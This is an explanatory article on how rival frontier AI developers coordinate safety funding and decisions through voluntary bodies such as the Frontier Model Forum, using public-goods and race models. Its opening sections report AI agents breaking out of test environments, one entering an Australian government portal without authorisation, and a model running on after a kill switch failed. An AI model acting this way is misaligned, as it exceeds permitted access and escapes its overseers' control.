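# How competing AI developers coordinate safety spending and decisions through voluntary bodies

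## Voluntary safety bodies and the AI developers that use them

A voluntary safety body is an organisation that competing companies choose to join to address dangers their products share. Members may leave at any time, and the body has only the powers they agree to give it. In artificial intelligence, these companies are the frontier developers, the few firms that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all train such models, while Amazon and Microsoft build their own models and also sell other developers' models through their cloud services. Their main voluntary safety body is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit association that some of them set up in 2023.

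In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had broken out of the closed environments in which the companies tested them. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Fladgate, collects the cases. In June, an OpenAI agent had entered the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation. On 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Since all four rivals had the same kind of failure, a test or fix that one of them paid for would probably have helped the other three.

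One firm's accident can also have consequences for its competitors. OpenAI's agent caused the Medicare incident, but when the Australian government released its review of the incident on 10 November, it also announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier developer operating in the country, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

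No authority makes these companies act together. The Australian plan has no draft legislation yet, and its duties (security controls, independent evaluation, rapid notice of incidents) would fall on each firm separately. The European Union's AI Act, already in force, also places its duties on each provider. In the United States, the government's Super Intelligence Force first met in October 2026. At that meeting it commissioned a report on AI risk and assigned one official to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In Britain, King Charles III launched AI principles on 4 December in front of executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The principles would have developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers do not intend them to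 shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). None of these measures obliges a developer to pay for a test that its rivals will use, or to hold back a model until the others do the same, so companies that want either have to agree on it themselves.

### What rivals can coordinate

Competing developers can coordinate their safety spending, use of shared resources such as tests and incident data, standards, and decisions about which models to train and release. How willing they are to do so depends largely on what each firm gives away to its competitors.

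A developer can pay into a common research fund without revealing anything about its next model to rivals, and few customers choose an AI product based on which funds its developer contributed to. The obstacle to contributing is that a developer can read the published research whether or not it paid.

Tests are cheaper still to share, because someone has to build them only once. The Virology Capabilities Test is a good example. The research group SecureBio built it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, and it consists of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all obtain the questions. Anthropic's use of the test does not make it any less useful to Google. (Leakage does: once the questions find their way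 into training data, a high score no longer means much.)

Incident data is just as easy to copy, but riskier to share. A developer that explains how someone got round its safeguards reveals a weakness to its competitors, and anyone who obtains the explanation can use it to try the same thing. That is presumably why the FMF's members signed a formal agreement in March 2025 before exchanging such material. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

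Safety standards can affect competition between developers. Some only supply a common vocabulary, which does not threaten any developer's business. The FMF, for example, has drafted a shared scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), which is open for comment until 21 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. But a standard that requires months of expensive testing before each release could favor large companies, because they can absorb the cost and a new entrant may not be able to. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, raised this concern in September 2026. Fladgate quote him as "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while they lobby for new regulation, and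 he warned that others could see this as "moat digging".

AI developers compete through their training and release decisions, since how capable a company's next model is and whether it comes out before a rival's largely determine who wins customers. A pacing agreement, in which developers agree to slow the growth of model capabilities until safety work catches up, would therefore restrain competition directly. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his call. Musk also proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, which would be a useful safety check and would also give each company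 an early look at its rivals' products.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, saying that developers already have strong incentives of their own to move at a safe pace. If he is right, a voluntary body has little to do beyond passing on information and tests. But if Amodei is right, the body would have to cover the decisions that rivals are least inclined to share, and easier forms of cooperation would not solve the main problem.

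### Trade associations, standards organisations, self-regulators and regulators

Press reports use several names, often loosely, for the organisations that do this kind of work. These organisations differ in who runs them and what they can do to a firm that refuses to cooperate.

- A trade association is an organisation that firms in one line of business set up and pay for to advance their common interests. A national association of restaurant owners is a familiar case. It publishes advice, runs courses and puts the owners' case to lawmakers, but it cannot close a member's kitchen.
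- A standards organisation brings together the makers and users of a product to write technical specifications, which firms then adopt by choice unless a law or a contract requires them. The International Organization for Standardization publishes the specification for A4 paper, which is why the same sheet fits printers of every make.
- A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and enforces them, with or without a government supervisor. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, does this for brokerage firms in the United States, and can fine a broker or bar one from the business.
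- A regulator is a public agency with legal power to enforce rules on firms whether they consent or not. The health inspector who can shut a dirty restaurant works for one.

AI already has conventional standards organisations, such as the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which had 146 members in February 2026 and develops open protocols so that AI agents and tools from different makers can work together. These standards need little enforcement, because a company that ignores them ends up with a product that does not connect to anyone else's. Companies have no such incentive to follow safety standards, because a model released without a safety test works just as well for the customer and may reach the market sooner. An organisation that writes safety standards therefore has to give firms another reason to follow them, which is one argument for a self-regulatory organisation over a pure standards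 organisation.

These bodies also differ in whether a firm can escape a rule by resigning. It can in a voluntary body, but not in a formal institution, whose authority rests on law. Regulators are formal institutions, trade associations are nearly always voluntary, and self-regulatory organisations can be either. FINRA's own members run much of its work, but US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A voluntary body could copy FINRA's rulebook and committees, but it would lack the legal authority that makes brokers obey.

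### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Earlier that month, the White House had announced a voluntary agreement on AI safeguards with the same four companies plus Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*). The founders' announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, described a "new industry body" that would advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and support applications of AI to problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. For the first year, the founders planned to concentrate on best practices, research and information sharing. The research would start with a public library of tests for frontier models.

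The objective about beneficial applications has since gone. On its website the Frontier Model Forum now gives three core mandates:

- to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security;
- to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security;
- to facilitate information sharing on the subject among government, academia, civil society and industry.

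The FMF's focus has also narrowed from safe and responsible development in general, as described in the 2023 announcement. It now deals primarily with significant risks to public safety and security, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. A shared approach has the most obvious value for these risks, because the damage from a single misused model would extend beyond its developer's customers.

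None of the mandates gives the body power to require anything of its members. The work has mostly consisted of producing documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, on subjects from biological safety thresholds to the security of AI agents. The FMF exchanges information, supports research and describes good practice, which places its work at the end of the range described above where members give up little by sharing. Its published mandates do not cover deciding when a member may train or release a model.

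Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum explained when it admitted them that, like the founders, they had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safeguards in their development process. Inflection was then the only one of the seven companies in the July 2023 White House agreement that was not a member.

Membership appears to have stayed at six since then. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, in a copy dated 20 March 2026 and kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. No reports of a company joining or leaving after that had emerged by early December. The most notable non-member is xAI, whose head endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. No Chinese developer is a member either. Any practice the six agree on therefore does not cover some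 of their direct competitors.

Chris Meserole is the organisation's executive director. The founders announced his appointment on 25 October 2023, and he still held the post in September 2026. An operating board of representatives from the member firms oversees him, and the firms' membership fees pay for the work.

The FMF is legally a 501(c)(6) association, a category named after the section of the US tax code that exempts business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar groups from income tax. Such a group must promote the common interests of a line of business and may not distribute profits to private owners. It may make lobbying its main activity, whereas charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3), may lobby only to a limited extent. The FMF therefore has the legal form of a trade association. Confino called it a trade organisation from the start, though the FMF describes itself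 as an "industry-supported non-profit".

The Frontier Model Forum states that it does not lobby. Whether that is accurate depends on the definition of lobbying. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino in 2023 that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. By that measure the Forum does some lobbying. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it sent five public comments to US government bodies, including a response on the administration's AI Action Plan, and on 4 June 2026 it testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. US disclosure law defines lobbying more narrowly, excluding testimony to Congress and written comments in public proceedings, so the statement can be true in the legal sense. The statement also covers only the Forum itself. Its member companies lobby governments under their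 own names, and the Forum's legal form would allow them to change its policy on lobbying later.

### Other arrangements, by date

- Late 2023: the AI Safety Fund (AISF), a pooled fund for safety research that the FMF's four founding firms and several philanthropic donors set up.
- September 2026: embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer, which Amodei proposed in his essay on pacing.
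- 15 September 2026: the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), on which OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026); the name is tentative and the companies hoped to launch by early 2027, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.
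- 29 September 2026: the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that six technology companies signed with the US president.

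## Why competing developers underpay for shared safety

A public good is something that benefits everyone once it exists, including those who did not pay for it. Street lighting is the usual example, and published safety research and tests also qualify. Firms tend to underpay for such work because each weighs its costs against its own benefits and ignores what its rivals would gain.

### Six firms and a shared research fund

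Suppose six developers can each put one unit of money into shared safety research, and every unit is worth 0.3 to each of the six, including the firm that paid. One unit therefore brings total benefits of 1.8, so the group gains most if all six pay. But a firm that pays alone gets back only 0.3 and loses 0.7.

| Firms that pay | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
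| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | – | 4.8 |

At least four firms must pay into the fund before those paying come out ahead. When four pay, each of them gains 0.2 overall, while each of the two firms that don't pay gains 1.2. However many firms are paying, any one of them would be 0.7 better off if it stopped and the others continued.

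So the fund's survival depends on what the other firms do when one leaves. Economists worked this out for environmental treaties, which countries can refuse to join or later leave, as firms can with a voluntary body. Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, called an agreement "self-enforcing" if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) sets out a simple version of the theory with the same structure as the six-firm example.

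In one example, a fund has five members who each gain 0.5. If one leaves, the other four still gain 0.2 each, so they continue and the leaver gains 1.2. One member will therefore leave. If one of the remaining four also left, the other three would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they would stop too, and the leaver would gain nothing instead of 0.2. All four therefore stay. Neither outsider wants to join, because joining would cut its gain from 1.2 to 0.5. The fund remains at four members only because another departure would end it.

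In general, the stable size of the fund is the cost of a unit divided by its benefit to one firm, rounded up. Here, 1 divided by 0.3 is 3.33, which gives four. If research became twice as useful, worth 0.6 to each firm, two payers would be enough to make the fund worthwhile for its members, and the fund would shrink to two. The six firms would then gain 5.2 in total out of a possible 15.6, or a third, whereas the fund of four achieves two thirds of the possible gain. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) reached a similar conclusion, that cooperation is often harder to achieve when there is most to gain from it.

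McEvoy and Stranlund found that when members must pay for an agency to enforce their agreement, fewer agreements are worth making, but those that form have more members. In the six-firm example, if monitoring added 0.25 to each member's costs, the fund would need five paying members instead of four.

Barrett credits Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) with the observation that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. Frontier AI is a favourable case by that standard, because it has only about half a dozen large Western developers and they deal with one another constantly. Olson also pointed out that a member with a big enough stake may pay for a public good by itself. A developer that gained 1.2 from each unit of research, perhaps because it had far more customers to protect, would fund the research whatever the others did, and the others would benefit without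 paying.

Full membership does not show that a group has overcome free riding. Barrett notes that every country with a stake in a problem may sign a treaty that requires very little, since a more demanding one would drive some of them out. The Frontier Model Forum has six members and apparently none has left, but members would also be likely to stay in a body that required too little of them to be worth leaving.

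The model makes several assumptions that do not hold for real developers. It treats the firms as identical and assumes that each either pays in full or pays nothing. It also assumes that if one of the four members left, the other three would close the fund. They might instead carry on at a small loss in the hope that the fourth returned, or persuade an outsider to take its place, and a firm that expected this would be more willing to leave. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, observed that the consensus that groups will be small rested on particular worked examples, including this one. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that a group can be large, and grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially.

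A more serious complication is that firms that expect to deal with one another for years can punish a free rider later. A standard result in game theory holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any level of cooperation this way. Barrett doubts that this result applies to treaties, because it assumes the parties never renegotiate. In practice, once a member has broken the agreement, the others often prefer to strike a new bargain than to carry out a punishment that also hurts them. AI developers could renegotiate just as easily, so a firm that foresees this has less to fear from breaking an agreement.

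### Total, best and weakest effort

Not all safety work adds up across firms the way spending does in the six-firm example. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three kinds of public goods: those whose supply is the sum of all contributions, those that depend only on the largest contribution, and those that depend only on the smallest.

Progress in basic research depends mostly on total effort. More people studying how to read a model's internal reasoning, or how agents behave unsupervised, will usually find out more, and it matters little which company employs them. The six-firm arithmetic applies to this work with little change.

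The value of testing for a dangerous capability depends on the best test available. Once the Virology Capabilities Test exists, five inferior versions add almost nothing. If such a test costs 1 to build and is worth 0.3 to each of six firms, no firm will build it alone, but if all six split the bill, each pays about 0.17 and comes out 0.13 ahead. This is a good argument for a pooled fund like the one that paid for the virology test, but firms are still tempted to free ride because those that don't contribute get the same test.

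Preventing accidents often depends on the developer that makes the least effort. After the Medicare incident, for instance, the other developers' precautions did not spare them from the duties that Australia proposed. The same applies to the theft of a dangerous model, because the thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. A firm cannot free-ride on the others in the ordinary way here, because if the common level of safety is the lowest one, a firm that cuts its precautions lowers its own safety too. But careful firms get nothing for their spending while one careless firm remains, and that firm may not belong to any body they have set up.

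Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these differences in experiments where players contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding is lowest under weakest effort and highest under best effort. This suggests that developers need joint funding most for tests. For accident prevention, they would mainly need to know what the others are doing if precautions took only money, but precautions also take AI developers time.

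### When safety costs a place in the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest in which the firm that takes fewer precautions finishes sooner. It works as follows:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
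4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team can overtake most of its rivals by dropping its precautions when μ is small, but it gains little from doing so when μ is large, because ability then decides the race.

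Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). With six teams (n = 6), full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 3, each team settles at a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

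If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity between them. The weakest teams therefore take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is limited to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), its safety level is 0.2. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would have an incentive to cut its own precautions and overtake it.

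The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 3:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Six teams, e = 1 | Six teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 15% | 57% | 27% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 60% | 38% |

More teams and more enmity generally increase the danger. Surprisingly, so does giving teams more information about their own progress and one another's, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to hurry. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's progress than for each to know only its own. And if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

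The model covers only information about who is ahead, so it doesn't count against every body through which developers exchange information. Learning that a certain safeguard fails, for example, helps a rival to be safe without telling it much about the race. Of the material that Frontier Model Forum members have agreed to exchange, news of dangerous capabilities is closer to the kind of information in the model, and what developers would learn from Musk's idea of testing rivals' unreleased models is closer still. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the teams from building the trust they would need for an agreement.

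The model makes strong assumptions, namely that the race has one finishing line and one winner, each team picks its safety level once, and a disaster is equally bad for all of them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that firms which enter a market late often do better than the pioneers. If being first is worth little, developers have little reason to skimp on safety to get there. The present market, in which several developers sell rival models and replace them every few months, looks more like a perpetual race, so the model's percentages should not be taken as estimates. But its explanation of why a close rival makes a firm less careful does not depend on a finishing line, and Askell and colleagues reach the same conclusion about close competitors.

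### When each would act if sure of the others

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when a firm would choose to develop responsibly if it was unsure whether its rival would do the same. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival's cooperation. The firm receives a if both cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone does not, and d if neither does. It should cooperate when

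p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Suppose a precaution costs each firm 1 and is worth 1.8 to each, but only if all of them adopt it, as when preventing an accident depends on the firm that makes the least effort. With two firms, each gains 0.8 if both adopt the precaution (a), loses 1 if it adopts alone (b), and gets 0 if it doesn't adopt (c and d). A firm is therefore better off adopting if it thinks the other is more than 56% likely to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch hares alone. Neither firm gains by skipping the precaution if the other adopts it, but both may hold back because they doubt the other will. With six firms, if the others decide independently, a firm has to be about 89% sure of each of them to be more than 56% sure of all five.

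Competition can turn this into a harder problem. Suppose a firm gains customers worth 0.9 if it skips the precaution while its rival takes it. If it takes the precaution too, it gains only 0.8, so it does better by skipping it however much it trusts its rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone will not solve it because something has to change the payoffs.

Much of the disagreement over voluntary bodies is about which of these games the developers are playing. In an assurance game, firms may only need to let each other see what they are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a body also has to make cheating less profitable or cooperation more profitable. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely in either game: more trust, a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that cheats, and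 a larger shared loss when nobody cooperates. They add that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, because a firm that cheats now loses future cooperation.

The paper acknowledges that it leaves out three complications. A firm can be partly responsible, it can neglect safety unintentionally, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. The last problem seems the most damaging for AI, because even a developer's own staff can find it hard to say whether a model has passed a danger threshold.

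### What people do in experiments

Public-goods experiments test a small version of the six-firm problem. In a common design, four players each receive 20 tokens and privately decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 per token while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Purely selfish players would give nothing, but real players usually give a fair amount at first, then less and less over the rounds.

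Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline in contributions to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but slightly less than the others. Contributions therefore fall each round, even if few players set out to exploit anyone. A voluntary fund whose members each aimed to pay slightly less than the average would shrink in the same way.

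*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes experiments in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. A selfish player would never do this, because it costs money and brings no material return. Many players did it anyway, and they punished others more heavily the further those players fell below the group's standard. With the threat of punishment, cooperation rose sharply and became nearly complete, whereas contributions had decayed without it.

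People do not always set up penalties, even when they can. In the 2024 experiment *Learning from regulatory failure*, groups managed a shared resource and could agree on their own rules. While 96% agreed on how to conserve it, only about a third agreed on any way to enforce this, and 54% decided against penalties. Groups with enforcement had a higher median score, 397.5 tokens against 357.7 for the rest. Because the groups chose their own rules, some of that gap may reflect differences in the kind of group willing to adopt penalties. In the last round of discussion, groups that coordinated their punishments had a median of 428.5, the highest of any arrangement.

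These players saw exactly what everyone had contributed and punished out of anger as much as calculation, whereas an AI developer answers to shareholders and often cannot observe its rivals' safety work at all. Still, the results suggest that the models predict too little cooperation at the start but are about right on how it decays when free riding has no consequences.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause alone

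Anthropic tried for more than two years to lead by example. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. The pledge did not depend on what other developers did, so Anthropic was offering to act like the firm in the six-firm example that contributes alone.

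Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, published on 24 February 2026, replaced hard commitments with public goals, against which the company will grade itself. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. It also requires the company to publish risk reports every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

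Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it could neither rule out that a model was dangerous nor make a strong case to others that it was. For example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that does not prove they would help someone build a weapon, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are out before the results are. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and government action had been slow. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the most capable models on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

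Free riding explains only part of this. Even a developer with no competitors would struggle with poor measurement and with security that nobody yet knows how to build. But ambiguous evidence also makes it harder to persuade rivals, and a developer that pauses without them loses a great deal while reducing the danger only a little. The company fared better with cheaper safeguards, and rivals followed where they could afford to. It introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one.

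Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider says the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers made no similar commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. If the insider is right, the 2023 pledge was always closer to an assurance game, in which Anthropic offered to go first and see whether others followed. Seven months after Anthropic withdrew the pledge, its chief executive was asking the other developers to slow down together.

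### The view that firms already have reason enough

Zuckerberg rejects the premise that competing developers underspend on safety. In a post on X on 15 September 2026, he argued that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", as Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reported. Companies also face "significant liability" if their systems cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He gave the example of Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to make it safer, without asking its rivals to do the same. He does favour outside scrutiny, and Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him calling independent evaluators "industry best practice".

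In the six-firm example, this would mean that a unit of safety is worth more than 1 to the firm that pays for it. For some kinds of safety that is surely true. A developer whose agent deletes a customer's files loses the customer, so it has a reason to prevent this even without an industry body. Askell and colleagues accept the general point. They think drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear most of the cost of their failures.

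They doubt that the same holds for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and many of the people it might harm are not buyers. In the Medicare incident, for example, the agent intruded on a government's system, not a customer's. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to guard against the largest accidents.

The Muse delay is evidence that a large developer will sometimes accept a delay for safety on its own, although the evidence comes from Meta's own account. It is weaker evidence that developers will take precautions that mainly protect strangers or rivals. Zuckerberg said Meta delayed Muse because this was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", and a firm needs no agreement to take a precaution that is good for both the public and itself.

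## How a voluntary body raises money from rivals

A voluntary body cannot tax its members, so it has to divide its costs in a way that makes each member prefer paying to leaving. The simplest rule is equal dues. Dues can also be proportional to revenue, sometimes with a minimum and maximum payment. A body can also charge for particular services, seek matching funds from a government or donor, or accept staff, computing time and access to models instead of money.

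### Dividing a budget of 60 among six firms

Suppose six firms have annual revenues of 300, 100, 65, 65, 40 and 30, and want to spend 60 a year on shared safety work.

| Firm's revenue | Equal dues | Proportional dues | Proportional dues, cap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 65 | 10 | 6.5 | 9.75 |
| 65 | 10 | 6.5 | 9.75 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 4.5 |

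With the cap, the largest firm pays 15 instead of 30. The other five make up the difference in proportion to their revenue, so their rate rises from 10% of revenue to 15%.

The largest firm pays least under equal dues and most under proportional dues, while the reverse is true for the four smallest. The firm with revenue of 100 pays 10 under either rule, but 15 under the cap, which is as much as a rival three times its size pays.

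Whether a firm is tempted to leave depends on what the work is worth to it. A bigger firm may have more to lose from an accident, so suppose the work is worth a fifth of revenue to each firm: 60, 20, 13, 13, 8 and 6. Under equal dues, the two smallest firms then pay 10 each for work worth only 8 and 6 to them. If the work is instead worth 20 to every firm, the largest firm overpays under proportional dues, which come to 30. With the cap, no firm pays more than the work is worth to it under either assumption.

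Even a firm that gets good value may leave, because it can still read the published research. If the smallest firm stopped paying proportional dues, the budget would fall only from 60 to 57. The firm would save 3 and lose 0.3 in value, if it values the work at a fifth of its revenue. The largest firm would save 30 by leaving but lose as much in value, because the budget would halve. Small firms therefore have more to gain from free riding, although a large firm's departure would do more damage.

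A floor sets the least a firm can pay. If the minimum in the capped example were 6, the smallest firm would pay 6 instead of 4.5, and its rivals would save a total of 1.5. Trade associations often get a similar effect with revenue bands. SEMI (2019), whose members supply the chip industry, charged corporate members with revenue of $5 million or less $2,675 a year, except for start-ups, which paid $670. Members with revenue above $2.5 billion paid $22,150, about eight times the $2,675 rate, although their revenue was at least 500 times as large.

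AI developers would also have to agree on which revenue to count. Nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue comes from AI, but Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, retail and other software. If total revenue counted, those four would pay almost all of the cost. If only AI revenue counted, someone would have to decide how much of Google's search advertising revenue depends on AI.

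The chip industry has also had to decide which revenue counts towards fees. Natcast, the non-profit chosen to run a US research centre for semiconductors, based company fees on chip-related revenue, including sales of equipment, materials and software used to make chips. Natcast's *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) also offered members a discount of 66% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, so joining was cheaper before the centre had produced much.

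### Fees, matching money and payment in kind

A body can charge for a service if it can withhold the service from those who don't pay. Some of SEMI's specialist groups require extra dues from participants, and firms outside the association pay more than its members do. A testing body could similarly charge a developer for each model it examined, but that would give the developer a reason to submit fewer models or to skip a second test after changing one. An annual fee that covered any number of tests would avoid this problem.

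Government matching increases the research each firm's payment funds, but it may not increase the total. In the earlier example, a unit of research was worth 0.3 to each of six firms, and four of them paid. Suppose a government adds one unit for every unit a firm pays. Each payment is now worth 0.6 to every firm, so two payers are enough to make the fund worthwhile, and by the same reasoning as before, only two would stay. They would pay 2 and the government would add 2, for a total of 4, the same amount the four firms raised without matching. Real firms don't behave this mechanically, but a government that wants more research, rather than cheaper research for the firms, should probably make its match depend on how many of them pay.

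Donors can also contribute without a matching formula. Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the individual donor Jaan Tallinn contributed to the AI Safety Fund alongside its founding firms.

Some members' contributions are more useful as expertise or data than as money. When the Frontier Model Forum released its framework for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic's head of public affairs credited security experts from across the member companies with putting it together. The Forum would have struggled to hire people who knew each company's safeguards as well. Members of World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which compiles chip sales figures, get its information on a "give and take basis", so a company that wants the data has to supply its own.

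Computing time and access to unreleased models could be the most valuable contributions to a testing body. Only the developer can give access to its own unreleased model, and doing so may cost it little money. But unlike dues, such contributions are hard to value and leave the donor with some control. A company that lends staff decides whom to send, and one that lends computers could take them back during a dispute.

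### Pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

A firm may be willing to pay its share but afraid of being the only one that does. An assurance contract removes that risk. Each firm promises a sum but pays only if the promises together reach a target, which economists call the provision point.

In the example with six identical firms, suppose each promises to contribute one unit only if all six do. A firm that signs gains 0.8 if the others sign too and loses nothing if they don't. A firm that refuses gains nothing, because its refusal cancels the plan. All six therefore have good reason to sign, whereas without the condition each would do better by letting the others pay.

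The economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a more flexible version in 1989, in which each contributor chooses how much to give and gets it back if the total falls short. They showed that this arrangement can raise exactly the cost of a worthwhile project, without anyone paying more than the project is worth to them. Once the pledges just meet the target, any contributor that cut its pledge would leave the project unfunded. But their result assumes that the contributors know what the project is worth to one another.

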